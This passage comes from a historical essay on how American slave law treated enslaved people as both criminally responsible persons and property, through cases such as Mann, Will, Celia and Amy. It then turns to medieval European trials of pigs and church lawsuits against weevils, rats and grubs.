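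Ruffin accepted Lydia's humanity, and his reasoning depended on it. Parents and the masters of apprentices have limited authority, he wrote, because they use it for the young person's good, whereas the purpose of slavery is the master's profit and security. He reasoned that no argument could convince a slave that she had a natural duty to work for someone else's benefit and that only force would make her obey, so the master's power "must be absolute, to render the submission of the slave perfect". Ruffin admitted that this was harsh and that everyone must reject it as a moral principle. If a court asked which of a master's powers were right in the abstract, he wrote, the answer would "probably sweep away all of them".

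Ruffin therefore came close to accepting the fourth step as a matter of morals, but he refused to let judges act on it. He presumed that an owner kept every power that no statute had removed, whereas Clarke applied the same presumption to the rights of slaves. This difference affected the outcome more than any disagreement about whether slaves were persons.

Five years later the court judged an enslaved man who had fought back. In January 1834 Will, who was enslaved by James Battle of Edgecombe County, quarrelled with the enslaved foreman over a hoe, broke it and went off to work at a cotton mill, according to NCpedia's *State v. Negro Will*. The overseer, Richard Baxter, took a gun and told the foreman to follow with a whip. Will came respectfully when Baxter called him, but ran when he learned what Baxter intended. Baxter shot him in the back. The wound was likely to kill him, but Baxter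 then chased him with the help of several enslaved men. When they seized him, six to eight minutes at most after the shot, Will used a knife to get free, and one of the cuts killed Baxter.

The lawyer for the state relied on Mann's case. He argued that because a master could lawfully use any violence short of killing, and a lawful act could not count as provocation, Will was guilty of murder. He also warned that if judges recognized the passions of slaves, each privilege would make slaves want another until "nothing short of absolute emancipation would satisfy".

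Justice William Gaston, writing for a unanimous court, held that the killing was manslaughter. Murder required malice, and he considered the terror and resentment of a man with a near-fatal wound ordinary human weakness rather than malice. He rejected the idea that only a crime by Baxter could count as provocation. Baxter would have been guilty of manslaughter or murder if Will had died of his wound, but had committed no crime under the rule in Mann's case if Will recovered. Gaston reasoned that Will's state of mind during the struggle could not depend on whether he later got well.

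Gaston left most of the master's power intact. He repeated that a slave's general duty was "unconditional submission" and said that Will had breached it by running away. If Will had resisted before the shot and killed Baxter, he would have been guilty of murder. Ruffin was chief justice by then, so he evidently thought the decision compatible with his own in Mann's case. Gaston spoke publicly against slavery but owned slaves, a contradiction Barbara Jackson examines in an article on his judicial work.

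In *State v. Caesar* (1849) the court extended the principle to an enslaved man who killed a white man for beating his friend, but this time Ruffin dissented.

### Celia's trial

Robert Newsom, a Missouri farmer, bought Celia in 1850, when she was fourteen, and raped her repeatedly over the next five years. In 1855, pregnant and ill, she asked his daughters to make him stop and warned Newsom that she would hurt him if he came to her cabin. When he came on the night of 23 June, she struck him twice with a stick, killed him and burned his body. The trial testimony, excerpted in Teaching Legal History's *State of Missouri v. Celia (1855)*, shows that she confessed after a neighbour threatened her with a rope and told her she could keep her children if she talked. She insisted she had meant only to hurt Newsom.

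Celia's lawyers based their defence on a Missouri statute that made it a crime to take "any woman unlawfully against her will" and force her to be "defiled". A woman who killed a man while resisting this crime was legally justified. Cullen-DuPont, in *State of Missouri v. Celia, a Slave*, reports that the lawyers asked Judge William Hall to tell the jury that "any woman" included enslaved women. Hall refused. According to Famous Trials, he rejected nine defence instructions on motive or degree of guilt. He told the jurors that Celia "had no right to kill" Newsom for coming into her cabin and talking to her about having intercourse.

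The jury convicted her of first-degree murder. The state supreme court refused to postpone the execution, finding "no probable cause" for an appeal, and the sheriff hanged her in December.

Missouri gave Celia three lawyers, a jury and a chance to apply to its highest court, more than Virginia allowed enslaved defendants. She could not testify at her trial, but according to Famous Trials, Missouri, like most states, barred criminal defendants in general from testifying. She lost because Hall would not let the jury consider the one legal argument that fitted what had happened to her. Cullen-DuPont, citing the historian Melton McLaurin, explains that his decision followed from Missouri law, which treated the rape of an enslaved woman by a stranger as trespass on her owner's property. An owner could not trespass on his own property.

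### "Any person" in a federal statute

Four years later in Virginia, the meaning of another general word, "person," decided the case of Amy, the enslaved woman whom Chief Justice Taney thought a court could not sensibly fine. She had stolen a letter from the post office at Union Furnace, in Patrick County. The federal statute prescribed two to ten years in prison for "any person" who did this, and her owner's lawyer, John Howard, argued that the term did not include slaves.

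In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Howard conceded that a slave was a human being, with intellect, feeling and will, but argued that the statute applied only to legal persons, who had property and liberty to lose. If it included slaves, he argued, the constitutional right to a jury of one's peers would require a jury of twelve slaves, which he thought absurd. The district attorney replied that he could best prove Amy was a person by asking the judges to look at her.

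Like slavery's opponents, Howard assumed in his reply that legal duties and rights go together, but he concluded that slaves, having no rights, could have no legal duties. In that sense, he told the court, "the slave is not bound to obey the laws". He argued that a state could still punish slaves, but only as discipline that their masters imposed through legislation, and he compared this with laws that order the killing of dangerous animals. The comparison was degrading, and it also suited Amy's owner, who wanted her whipped and returned to work, not held in a distant federal prison.

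Taney rejected Howard's assumption that duties and rights must go together. A slave was both property and a person, he wrote, and "as a person, he is bound to obey the law". The Constitution used the word "person" for slaves in three clauses, so a court should read the word in an act of Congress to include slaves unless the act's purpose plainly excluded them. This act was meant to protect the mail, which a slave could rob as easily as anyone else. Taney also used one of the slave's legal disabilities as a reason for holding her responsible. If slaves were exempt, he wrote, criminals would train them to steal letters and escape punishment themselves, because a slave could not testify against them.

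Howard also argued that imprisoning Amy took her owner's property for public use, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation, and pointed out that Virginia paid for slaves it hanged or transported. Taney replied that the amendment applied when the government used a slave as property, for example by making him drive wagons for an army. When the government punished Amy, he said, it was dealing with her as a person, and her owner's loss was incidental. He added that anyone who owned human beings ran the risk that they would commit crimes. Taney left it to Congress to decide whether fairness called for a payment, and upheld the conviction.

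Taney read "any person" in a penal statute to include Amy, although Hall had earlier refused to read "any woman" to include Celia in a statute that would have protected her. The judges were applying different laws, so neither contradicted himself. But Taney's rule, that general words include slaves unless the purpose of the law plainly shows otherwise, would have helped Celia. The purpose of a law against rape applied fully to her, and the obstacle to protecting her was her owner's claim to her body.

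### A choice that slaves could not make

The clearest judicial statement of how the law treated slaves as both persons and property came in an 1861 case about a will. An Alabama slaveholder had directed his executor to take the people he enslaved to a free state or to Liberia, "as the said slaves may prefer", and the state's supreme court had to decide whether they could legally make that choice.

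Justice R. W. Walker, in *Creswell's Executor v. Walker*, held that slaves could not legally choose freedom under a will. He reasoned that the choice was a civil act because it would change the ownership of property, and that in civil matters slaves were "things, not persons". A gift of freedom that depended on their choice was therefore void. Courts in six other Southern states had upheld similar wills, but Walker thought that only one of those courts had properly considered the question.

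Walker had to answer Thomas Cobb, a Georgia lawyer whose treatise on slavery was a standard work. Cobb, who was no critic of slavery, could not see how a slave could have no will in law and still be "responsible criminally for his acts". Walker called the distinction obvious, reasoning that slaves could commit crimes because they were rational human beings but could not perform civil acts because they were slaves. He denied that this left them unprotected and listed the protections Alabama gave them, including punishment of masters who treated them inhumanely, jury trials for everything above petty theft and, in some cases, a lawyer at public expense.

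Walker accepts the first three steps completely and stops there, but his answer restates the rule more than it justifies it. He said openly that public policy made slaves persons for one purpose and things for the other. The policy was also inconsistent about choice. Johnson (1997) notes in *Inconsistency, Contradiction, and Complete Confusion* that by 1860 most Southern states allowed free Black people to choose enslavement.

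### Madison and Douglass

Politicians had drawn opposite conclusions from the punishment of slaves long before these cases. In *Federalist* 54 (1788) James Madison used the voice of an imaginary Southerner to defend the constitutional clause that counted three-fifths of a state's slaves towards its seats in Congress. The Southerner says that a slave, who can be sold and whipped at another's will, seems to belong with the irrational animals that the law classes as property. But the law also protects the slave's life and limbs and punishes him for violence against others, so it regards him as "a moral person" too. He concludes that the slave is a mixture of person and property, and that a fraction is the right way to count him.

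This is the argument up to step 3, but it led to more seats for the slaveholding states and no rights for the people counted. Madison's speaker did admit that if the law restored the rights it had taken from slaves, nobody could deny them equal representation. Seventy-one years later, Taney cited the same clause as proof that slaves were persons whom Congress could punish.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, made the case for abolition in a speech in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. He said he did not need to prove that a slave was a man, because slaveholders conceded it whenever they punished disobedience. He said that Virginia could execute a Black man for seventy-two crimes but a white man for only two of them, and that this acknowledged the slave as a "moral, intellectual and responsible being". He also pointed out that Southern states made it a crime to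 teach slaves to read but had no such laws about animals.

Douglass took step 3 from the slave codes and step 4 from the Declaration of Independence. He told his listeners, who were celebrating the Declaration's anniversary, that they had already declared human beings entitled to liberty. This makes the argument much stronger than one based on the criminal law alone, at least against anyone who accepted the Declaration and applied it to everyone. Taney rejected that reading of the Declaration in the Dred Scott case of 1857, holding that its framers had never meant to include Black people.

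### Whether the law contradicted itself

Historians have disagreed about whether the law of slavery was incoherent or merely unjust. In *The Peculiar Institution* (1956), Kenneth Stampp argued that a slave's status as property was incompatible with his status as a person, and that legislators and judges faced a dilemma whenever the two conflicted. He cited two neighbouring sections of Alabama's 1852 code. One secured the master's right to a slave's labour and obedience, and the other required the master to treat the slave humanely.

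Mark Tushnet, whose *The American Law of Slavery, 1810–1860* opens with Clarke's opinion in the Jones case, found a tension between legal categories. In a later book, as Johnson summarizes it, he traced this tension to two kinds of social relation. Slavery involved the enslaved person's whole life, whereas the ordinary law of property and contract had grown up around limited dealings for money. Southern lawmakers tried to develop a separate law for slaves but never finished it.

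Others find slaves' status as persons compatible with their status as property. Higginbotham and Kopytoff (1989), in *Property First, Humanity Second*, show that Virginia's civil courts readily recognized the humanity of slaves when doing so did not harm owners' interests. In *Summers v. Bean* (1856), a buyer wanted the particular people he had contracted for rather than money. Judge Moncure agreed, reasoning that slaves were "not only property but rational beings" whom buyers chose for their moral and intellectual qualities. He criticized an English judge who had treated slaves as interchangeable. Nobody asked the slaves what they wanted, and recognizing their humanity strengthened the buyer's claim to them.

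On logic alone, the historians who see no contradiction have the better case. A legal system can hold someone responsible for crimes without giving that person every civil power. The common law treated a fourteen-year-old as fully answerable for a felony but did not let him make most binding contracts until he was twenty-one. Walker's division between crimes and civil acts follows the same pattern.

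The comparison with children also shows the flaw in the division. The law restricted a child's powers for the child's benefit and for a limited time, as Ruffin pointed out when he explained why slavery was different. Nobody could justify a slave's permanent incapacity in that way. Stampp's dilemma was real in practice, because judges repeatedly had to decide which status would prevail, but they could always resolve it in the owner's favor. Taney's opinion is the main exception among these cases, since he let the owner bear the loss.

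### How far responsibility brought legal rights

Even if the law was not contradictory, treating slaves as offenders might have led judges to give them some of other defendants' rights. Thomas Morris's *Southern Slavery and the Law* (1996) partly supports this. In Johnson's account, Morris describes a fitful recognition of slaves as legal persons, driven partly by humanitarian and evangelical ideas. From the 1820s, enslaved defendants in much of the South gained jury trials, juror challenges, changes of venue and appeals. White defendants still had better protection. When a slave was the victim, the state seldom intervened unless the slave died.

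Will's case is the best example of such a gain. Once the court asked whether Will had acted with malice, it had to consider what he felt when Baxter shot him, and so had to treat his fear as human fear. The intent requirement helped him because the judges took it seriously. Celia's jury also had to decide what she intended, but Hall excluded the circumstances that explained her intentions.

Holding slaves criminally responsible did not automatically bring them legal protections. Virginia tried slaves as responsible offenders from 1692 until 1865 without giving them juries in its courts of oyer and terminer. Some protections also had a different basis. Clarke's definition of murder depended on the victim being human, so it would have protected an enslaved infant who could not have committed any crime. Owners also had their own reason to want fair trials, since a wrongful conviction could deprive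 them of a worker.

### Whether it weakened slavery

It is harder to show that the criminal law helped to end slavery, though it certainly gave abolitionists material. According to NC Anchor, antislavery newspapers across the North reprinted parts of Ruffin's opinion in Mann's case. They valued its frankness about the violence slavery required, not any concession that slaves had rights. So the opinion that most exposed slavery to criticism was one that denied an enslaved woman protection, while Gaston's more humane decision could make North Carolina's courts look fair.

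The state's lawyer in Will's case had predicted that recognizing a slave's passions would lead to emancipation, but it had not done so in North Carolina by the Civil War. Johnson summarizes a more plausible connection from James Oakes, who argues that everyday resistance forced Southern courts to acknowledge that slaves acted for themselves, and that people who escaped to the North then forced the whole country to argue about slavery. In this account, the court opinions were one effect of the pressure that enslaved people created by their own actions.

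Johnson warns that historians who know the Civil War is coming tend to find its causes in every tension in the law. Morris avoids this by treating the war as an interruption, and suggests that without it slavery might have evolved into some other form of dependent labour. Morris's suggestion is speculative, but Johnson's warning is sound. Courts had been trying slaves for crimes since the seventeenth century, and slavery expanded during most of that time.

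Saidiya Hartman goes further in *Scenes of Subjection* (1997), arguing that recognizing slaves as persons deepened their subjection because the law acknowledged their will mainly to prohibit or punish it. In her account, the law treated a slave as an extension of her master when she obeyed and as an agent when she resisted. Celia's case, which Hartman discusses, fits this view closely. The court treated Celia as having a will strong enough for first-degree murder but gave no legal effect to her refusal of Newsom. Amy's case fits too, since being a "person" brought her only a prison sentence. Hartman's argument accounts less well for Will's case, in which he escaped a murder conviction because the judges accepted that he could feel terror.

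## Court and execution records: trials of pigs and other domestic animals

The officials who tried pigs in late medieval France rarely explained their decisions, unlike Taney, Gaston and Ruffin, who wrote opinions. Most of the surviving evidence is financial. Litzenburger (2011), in *Les procès d'animaux en Lorraine (XIVe-XVIIIe siècles)*, relied mainly on account books that list the costs of jailing and hanging animals. In Burgundy, clerks recorded such payments among the duke's other expenses without comment.

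In these trials in secular courts, the animal was most often a pig and the victim a small child. Popular Science's *In medieval France, murderous pigs faced trial and execution* explains that pigs wandered freely through villages and could easily overpower a child that size.

### From arrest to the gallows

Agnel's 1858 collection, *Curiosités judiciaires et historiques du moyen âge*, describes the usual procedure. Officers locked the animal in the prison of the court that would try it. A prosecutor asked the court to charge it, and witnesses testified. The local judge then declared the animal guilty of homicide and sentenced it to hang. Agnel pieced this together from several cases, and few records contain every step.

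Some animals spent weeks or months in jail. In 1349 the prison at Pont-de-l'Arche in Normandy held a pig for 146 days at two deniers a day, the same rate it charged for a man suspected of stealing cloth. At Pacy-sur-Eure in 1400, officials kept a condemned sow for six weeks because the high court of Normandy was in session. They thought a pig's execution was unfit to put before the court, according to the record quoted in *L'exécution de la truie de Falaise en 1387* (Dubois, 2017).

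The earliest surviving minutes in Lorraine come from Moyenmoutier in 1572. The local judges consulted a higher court in Nancy before sentencing a pig, as they had to in any capital case.

Executions were public. In 1479 sergeants with maces escorted the cart carrying a pig to the gallows at Abbeville. A bill from Meulan, near Paris, dated March 1403, itemizes the cost of hanging a sow that had eaten a child. The hangman, who had travelled from Paris, received 54 sous, more than three-quarters of the total. Jail and the cart cost six sous each, the ropes two sous and eight deniers, and the hangman's gloves two deniers (twelve deniers made a sou). In 1349 a hangman summoned to Châtillon, in the duchy of Bar, refused to come until the court sent a mounted sergeant for him.

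The owner usually lost the animal and suffered no other penalty, but there were exceptions. In 1497 a court ordered the owners of a sow that had eaten a child's chin at Charonne to make a pilgrimage and bring back a certificate. Phillips (2026), in *'Animals were imprisoned in jails where humans were incarcerated'*, describes a case at Chartres in 1499 in which the dead child's parents owned the pig. The court fined them for failing to watch the child. In Lorraine in 1429 a court fined the villagers of Haumont six francs after their herd killed a child, but did not punish the animals.

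Few records mention what happened to the carcass. The court in the Charonne case had the sow's flesh cut up and thrown to dogs. In Normandy in 1399, officials burned one sow and threw another into a marl pit. People do not seem to have eaten these animals, which is consistent with the ban in Exodus on eating an ox that has gored someone to death.

### Savigny, 1457

*Casting Justice Before Swine* (Gins, 2023) details the fullest record of a pig trial, which comes from Savigny-sur-Étang in Burgundy. Shortly before Christmas 1456, a sow and her six piglets were caught killing a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. The lady of Savigny held them prisoner. Her prosecutor brought the case before a judge, Nicolas Quarroillon, on 10 January, and a counsellor of the duke of Burgundy attended. The record names nine witnesses.

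The trial record names only one defendant, the pigs' owner, Jehan Bailly. The prosecutor alleged that the pigs had committed "murder and homicide" through Bailly's "fault and blame". The judge asked Bailly three times whether he could give any reason why the sow should not be punished, and he replied that he had nothing to say.

After taking legal advice and considering the customs of Burgundy, the judge sentenced the sow to hang by its hind feet from a tree. An executioner from Chalon-sur-Saône, about 60 kilometres away, took it there on a cart and hanged it. Bailly received no punishment.

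The piglets were bloodstained, but nobody could prove that they had eaten any of the boy. The judge offered to return them to Bailly on condition that he guaranteed to bring them back if proof emerged. Bailly refused and gave up his claim, so the judge later awarded them to the lady of Savigny as ownerless property. Other courts were less careful about proof. In 1558, a court at Boucq in Lorraine had a whole herd killed because nobody could tell which pig had eaten a child.

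Burgundian custom prescribed hanging by the hind feet for most animals that killed a person, and the same punishment for Jews who did so. The rule deliberately degraded Jews by grouping them with animals. Gins cites the rule against scholars who think the trials raised pigs to human status, and argues that hanging a pig this way emphasized its inferiority. The argument is persuasive for Burgundy, but courts elsewhere did not generally hang animals upside down.

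The Savigny record's one serious weakness is that historians know it only from a transcript that the legal scholar Jacques Berriat-Saint-Prix published in 1829. Nobody has rediscovered the original.

### Falaise, 1386

The hangman's receipt from Falaise survives in the departmental archives of the Orne, and Dubois prints the original French. The receipt is dated 9 January 1386, which is 1387 by modern reckoning because the French year then began at Easter. The hangman, Nicole Morier, received ten sous for his work and ten deniers for gloves. The English version on Executed Today mistakenly lists the ten sous as payment for the glove.

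The French text also shows that the sow belonged to the dead baby's father, Jouvet Le Maçon, so making the owner compensate the family would have been pointless. Dubois suggests that officials may have wanted to make sure the death was not deliberate, since other court records show that people sometimes used pigs to dispose of an unwanted child's body.

The receipt contains no mention of a trial. Dubois infers from the dragging that a court had condemned the sow, but nothing shows how it reached its decision. Such hangings were not unusual in Falaise. The same hangman had hanged four young pigs there in 1383 and 1384 for killing three children, and in 1388 he hanged the hide of an ox that had killed a woman.

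Most of the famous details come from Pierre-Gilles Langevin, a priest at the church of the Holy Trinity in Falaise. In 1826 he wrote that the hangman had cut off the sow's snout, covered the wound with a human mask and dressed the animal in a jacket, breeches and white gloves. He also described a painting of the scene in his church, which he said had disappeared under whitewash around 1820. Yet he mentioned neither the costume nor the painting in his 1814 history of the town, when the painting should still have been visible.

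Around 1879 a local writer, Julien-Modeste Hurel, claimed to have washed part of the wall and uncovered a rider and a hanging figure. A visitor in 1892 found nothing. Dubois suspects that Hurel based his description on an engraving published in 1872. Paul Friedland, a historian of French executions, allows that there may have been a painting. The story that other pigs were brought to watch seems to come from a manuscript collection of "curious facts", which Dubois could not find.

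In 2013 a reviewer in the London Review of Books repeated the details about the costume and the fresco. The historian David Bell replied that the story might be fictional, since its only written source was a receipt printed in 1764. Bell was right to reject the detail about the costume but too sceptical about the hanging, because the original receipt exists.

### What the lists amount to

The American scholar E. P. Evans published the best-known list of cases in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906). The French historian Michel Pastoureau later compiled a shorter list for France.

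| Compiler | What the list covers | Cases | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | Animals and insects across western Christendom | More than 200 | 9th–20th centuries |
| Pastoureau | Kingdom of France | About 60 | 1266–1586 |
| Litzenburger | Animals and insects in Metz, Lorraine and Bar | 34 | 14th century–1733 |
| Gins | Pigs only | At least 52 | 13th–19th centuries |

The lists overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases more than once. By Gins's count, pigs account for over a quarter of all recorded proceedings against animals and more than half of those in premodern France. Gins includes any legal action against a pig, because the sources often do not show whether a trial took place.

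The secular cases are concentrated in northern and eastern France, although there were also trials in Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy. Eleven of the fifteen pig cases that Agnel lists by date are from the fifteenth century. Gins puts the peak for animal prosecutions of all kinds later, between 1500 and 1700, but that count includes church proceedings against pests.

Many later writers have relied on Evans, who himself relied heavily on earlier collectors. In *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, Frank checks one of Evans's entries, the supposed first trial of a pig. According to Evans, the monks of Sainte-Geneviève had a pig burned at Fontenay-aux-Roses in 1266 after it was convicted of eating a child. His source was an eighteenth-century historian, who quoted a writer of about 1300. In the quoted passage, the writer says only that the abbey's steward burned the pig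 "en la Cour". Frank argues that this means a courtyard, not a court of law, and that the steward probably burned the pig because it had become unclean. Stewards did have some judicial powers, so Frank cannot rule out a trial, but there is no sign of one in the text. Pastoureau's list also begins in 1266.

Accounts of the Savigny trial also contain errors. Pastoureau wrote that the sow confessed under torture, but neither Gins nor Dubois could find any basis for this in the record.

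### Did the courts think the pig meant it?

Some court records, taken literally, imply that pigs planned their attacks. Clerks often described killings by pigs as murder, which French legal writers defined as planned or secret killing. They distinguished it from homicide, which was committed openly or in the heat of the moment. But the Savigny judge convicted the sow of both murder and homicide for a single death, which looks more like a legal formula than a finding about its state of mind.

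No known record shows a judge asking what an animal had understood. In 1499 a court near Beauvais condemned a bull for killing a youth "par furiosité" (in a frenzy), although Roman jurists had excused insane people because they lacked reason. In 1416 a court in Lorraine dropped its case against four pigs because the child they had trampled survived.

Phillips finds no explicit evidence that anyone involved in the trials thought animals were rational, but thinks the proceedings strongly implied culpability. Dubois doubts that the animals' responsibility was really at issue. He suggests that the Savigny court may have been concerned that people would not want to eat pigs that had fed on human flesh, and so asked whether the piglets had eaten the boy. That may have been one concern, but the later ruling on the piglets also refers to whether they were "culpable" of the crime. By "culpable", the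 court seems to have meant that they had taken part in the killing, whether or not they understood it.

### A hearing for the owner

These trials differ from ordinary owner liability on the first of the four questions, whether the rule addresses the wrongdoer itself. Around 1317 a horse killed a man at Bondy, near Paris, and its owner moved it out of the court's reach. The judges made the owner pay a fine and the horse's value, then had an effigy of it dragged and hanged. If they had only wanted to hold the owner liable, the payment would have been enough. On the second question, the courts required proof that the animal had killed, at least in cases like Savigny, but not that it had understood or been at fault.

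The animals had no real hearing. Litzenburger found no mention of lawyers defending them in Lorraine. Leiden Medievalists Blog's *Homicidal Hogs* states that lawyers could defend accused pigs, but the lawyer it names, Barthélemy de Chasseneuz, is known for representing rats in a church court. Agnel mentions a written record of officers notifying a condemned pig of its sentence in prison near Chartres in 1499. Such reports are rare. Dubois cites only one outside the Falaise legend, published in 1829 from archives that have since disappeared.

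Owners and lords could appeal or petition to protect their own interests. In 1314 officers of the count of Valois hanged a bull at Moisy for killing a man. The hospital at Moisy appealed to the Parlement of Paris, the royal high court, which approved of the sentence but ruled that the count had no jurisdiction there. In 1379 pigs killed a swineherd's child at Saint-Marcel-lès-Jussey, and the authorities held the rest of the herd as accomplices. The duke of Burgundy pardoned the herd after a friar from the priory that owned it petitioned him.

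The trial records contain no rule that protected an animal from others for its own sake. Burgundian custom spared oxen and horses that killed people, but only so that the local lord could confiscate and sell them. This rule was not always followed, and the registers of Dijon record a death sentence on a horse in 1389 for killing a man.

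## Church pleadings: lawsuits against insects and rats

A bailiff could not lock up a swarm of weevils as the lady of Savigny had locked up her neighbour's sow, so villagers who were losing their vines or barley asked the Church to order the pests out. In parts of France, Switzerland and northern Italy, church courts sometimes held a trial first. According to *Animal Trials* (Dinzelbacher, 2002), the defendant in these vermin trials was always a group of animals. The earliest case Dinzelbacher found dates from 1338 or 1339, when the parish priest of Kaltern in the southern Tyrol cursed a swarm of grasshoppers after a trial by jury. Most of the others took place between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries.

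### From petition to curse

A case began when a community complained to its bishop or to the official, the judge who sat in the bishop's place. A procurator, or legal agent, wrote out the complaint and asked the court to make the animals stop. The court could respond with religious measures alone, such as public prayers and a procession. If it went further, it summoned the animals. *Vermin Trials* (Leeson, 2013) describes an officer reading the summons aloud in the places the animals frequented, up to three times. In 1659, when five communes around Chiavenna in northern Italy sued caterpillars, the court's officers posted the summons on a tree in each of five forests (Evans, 1906, *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals*).

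The insects never came to court, so the judge appointed a procurator to act for them and often an advocate to argue the law, and the two sides exchanged pleadings. A judge who found for the villagers ordered the pests to leave by a certain date, commonly within six days, and sometimes assigned them land to live on. Dinzelbacher reports that the judge might hold one of the creatures in his hand while he gave the order, and that courts often sent such specimens home to inform the rest. If the pests stayed, the judge pronounced a solemn curse. The people also had to hold processions and pay their tithes in full, and Leeson thinks the real purpose of the trials was to get the tithes paid.

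Gaspard Bailly, an advocate in Savoy, published a handbook in 1668 with specimen speeches for every stage of a case, from the villagers' petition to a judgment in Latin. According to Evans, the speeches are models for other lawyers to follow. They are good evidence of how a lawyer thought such a case should run, but they do not record an actual case. Leeson quotes them as if they came from a lawsuit that the people of Lombardy brought against locusts in 1541, but in Evans's account those locusts are only one of the plagues Bailly mentions.

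### Excommunication and anathema

Excommunication shut a person out of the Church and its sacraments, while an anathema was a formal curse. For Christians the two overlapped, and Leeson describes anathema as the gravest of three degrees of excommunication, imposed in a dramatic ceremony that delivered the offender's soul to Satan. But weevils had never belonged to the Church, so a lawyer could object that the Church had no way to expel them.

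Canon lawyers generally held that a court could anathematize animals but could not, strictly speaking, excommunicate them. According to Evans, an anathema was a curse that could also fall on those outside the Church, but one of its consequences, exclusion from the Church, affected only members. Some writers rejected the distinction because they read the Bible as teaching that all living creatures had shared in the Fall and would share in redemption.

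The choice of sanction mattered because lawyers believed a defective curse would fail. In Bailly's model trial, the bishop's proctor warns that an excommunication that misses its target rebounds on whoever issued it. The courts were less careful to distinguish between sanctions. In 1481 the church court at Mâcon told its clergy, in a single order, to curse, excommunicate and anathematize some destructive insects and mice. Dinzelbacher asks why, if the Church could excommunicate creatures outside it, it never used this weapon against Muslims.

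### The weevils of Saint-Julien

The wine-growers of Saint-Julien, a village in Savoy, first complained of small green weevils in 1545. Lawyers argued for both the growers and the weevils, but the church official gave no sentence. In May 1546 he declared that God had made the earth bear fruit for insects as well as for people, and that it would be wrong to proceed against the weevils hastily. He ordered masses on three successive days and processions round the vineyards, with at least two people from each household. He also told the villagers to repent and pay their tithes. The weevils disappeared soon afterwards.

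The weevils had returned by 1587. On 13 April the village's representatives asked the court of the bishop of Maurienne to inspect the damage, excommunicate the weevils, and appoint new lawyers to defend them, because both of the weevils' previous lawyers, from 1545, had died. The court chose Antoine Filliol as procurator and Pierre Rembaud as advocate.

Rembaud answered the complaint on 6 June. He argued that, according to Genesis, God created the animals before man, told them to multiply and gave every creeping thing the green plants for food. The weevils, he said, were therefore exercising a right they had held since the creation. He added that it was absurd to apply civil and canon law to beasts, which obeyed only natural law and instinct. He said the villagers would do better to fast and repent, as the people of Nineveh had done when Jonah warned them.

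François Fay replied for the village on 27 June. He argued that God had created animals before man only so that they would be ready to serve him, and that the Psalms put all things under man's feet. A week later Filliol pointed out that even if animals were subordinate to people, it did not follow that people had a right to excommunicate them.

The villagers were already trying to settle the case. On 29 June, after mass, they met in the square and voted to give the weevils a piece of land called La Grand Feisse, outside the vineyards. The villagers kept the right to cross it, use its springs, mine its ochre and take refuge there in wartime, as long as they did not harm the weevils' pasture. They promised a permanent deed if the weevils' lawyers inspected the land and approved it.

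Adjournments delayed the case for much of the summer. One hearing fell on a holiday, the defence had to wait for a copy of the other side's pleading, and the villagers asked for more time. The court then adjourned for the harvest. After that, the duke of Savoy's troops, marching over Mont Cenis to invade Saluzzo, held up the case until September.

On 3 September Filliol refused the land. He said it was barren and did not have enough suitable food, and he asked the court to dismiss the case and make the villagers pay the costs. The villagers' procurator insisted the land was full of trees and shrubs. The official appointed experts to examine it and reserved his decision.

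Nobody knows what he decided, because the last page of the record is damaged. Evans blames the damage on "rats or bugs of some sort". Notes in the margin list three florins for the inspection, sixteen for clerical work and seals, and three for the bishop's deputy, and give the date 20 December 1587. Humphrey (2011), in *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law*, writes that the weevils received a vineyard of their own. The record mentions only an offer of land outside the vineyards, which their lawyer turned down.

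### Chassenée and the rats of Autun

The most famous vermin trial is also one of the worst documented. Bartholomé Chassenée (also known as Barthélemy de Chasseneuz), a French lawyer, supposedly made his reputation by defending rats that had eaten the barley around Autun in Burgundy. In the story, he first argues that a single summons could not reach rats scattered over so many villages, and the court has a second one read from every pulpit in the area. When the rats still do not appear, he argues that cats make the journey dangerous and that nobody has to obey a summons to a place he cannot reach safely.

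Chassenée's own treatise, a legal opinion published in 1531, arose instead from a request by the people of Beaune that the church court at Autun excommunicate some insects, probably locusts or harvest-flies. The court had agreed, and Chassenée asked whether this was lawful. He considered whether a court could summon insects, whether they could appear through a procurator, which judge should try them and how an anathema differed from an excommunication.

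Chassenée concluded that church courts should try animals unless the penalty involved bloodshed, which is consistent with lay courts hanging pigs. He thought judges should presume that animals were lay people, so anyone who claimed they were clergy would have to prove it. Some of his reasoning was very loose. For example, he inferred that the Church could excommunicate birds because Virgil wrote that religion did not forbid farmers to snare them, and no snare was stronger than an anathema.

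Evans bases his account of the rat case on an 1820 report, which took the story from Jacques Auguste de Thou, a historian born after Chassenée's death. No court record of the case is known. The story also carried a moral about the persecution of the Waldensians, a Christian group. In 1540, when Chassenée was president of the high court of Provence and the court was considering whether to destroy Waldensian villages, a gentleman from Arles is said to have reminded him that he had once demanded a proper hearing even for rats. CCEL's *Campaign against the Vaudois of Mérindol and Cabrières* includes the episode, but with mice instead of rats.

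Later writers disagree on how the trial ended. Evans says no sentence is recorded, and Dinzelbacher says only that Chassenée won an extension. In Humphrey's version, the judge lets the matter drop because he cannot make the villagers keep their cats indoors. Dinzelbacher suspects that somebody confused Chassenée's own cases with others he only discussed. That would explain why Chassenée, who wrote about insects, is remembered as a lawyer for rats, but it does not rule out a real trial.

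A better-documented case does include a request for protection from cats. In 1519 the commune of Stelvio, in the Tyrol, sued field mice. The mice's lawyer, Hans Grinebner, argued that they ate harmful insects and enriched the soil, and asked for another place for them to live and a safe-conduct against dogs and cats. The judge banished the mice but gave the pregnant and the very young a safe-conduct and fourteen extra days to leave. Dinzelbacher, who dates the decision to 1520, says the documents are still in the local archives.

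### The bishop of Lausanne and the grubs

The fullest evidence of the procedure comes from the diocese of Lausanne. In 1478 the crops of Berne were being ruined by pests the people called *inger*, which Dinzelbacher identifies as cockchafer larvae. On the bishop's orders, a priest named Bernhard Schmid addressed the *inger* from the pulpit as an "irrational and imperfect creature". He gave them six days to leave, or else to appear at Wifflisburg at one o'clock on the sixth afternoon and justify staying through an advocate.

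Schmid also told the grubs that none of their kind had been in Noah's ark. Evans thinks this claim avoided a problem, since the Church could hardly curse creatures that God had made, called good and saved from the flood.

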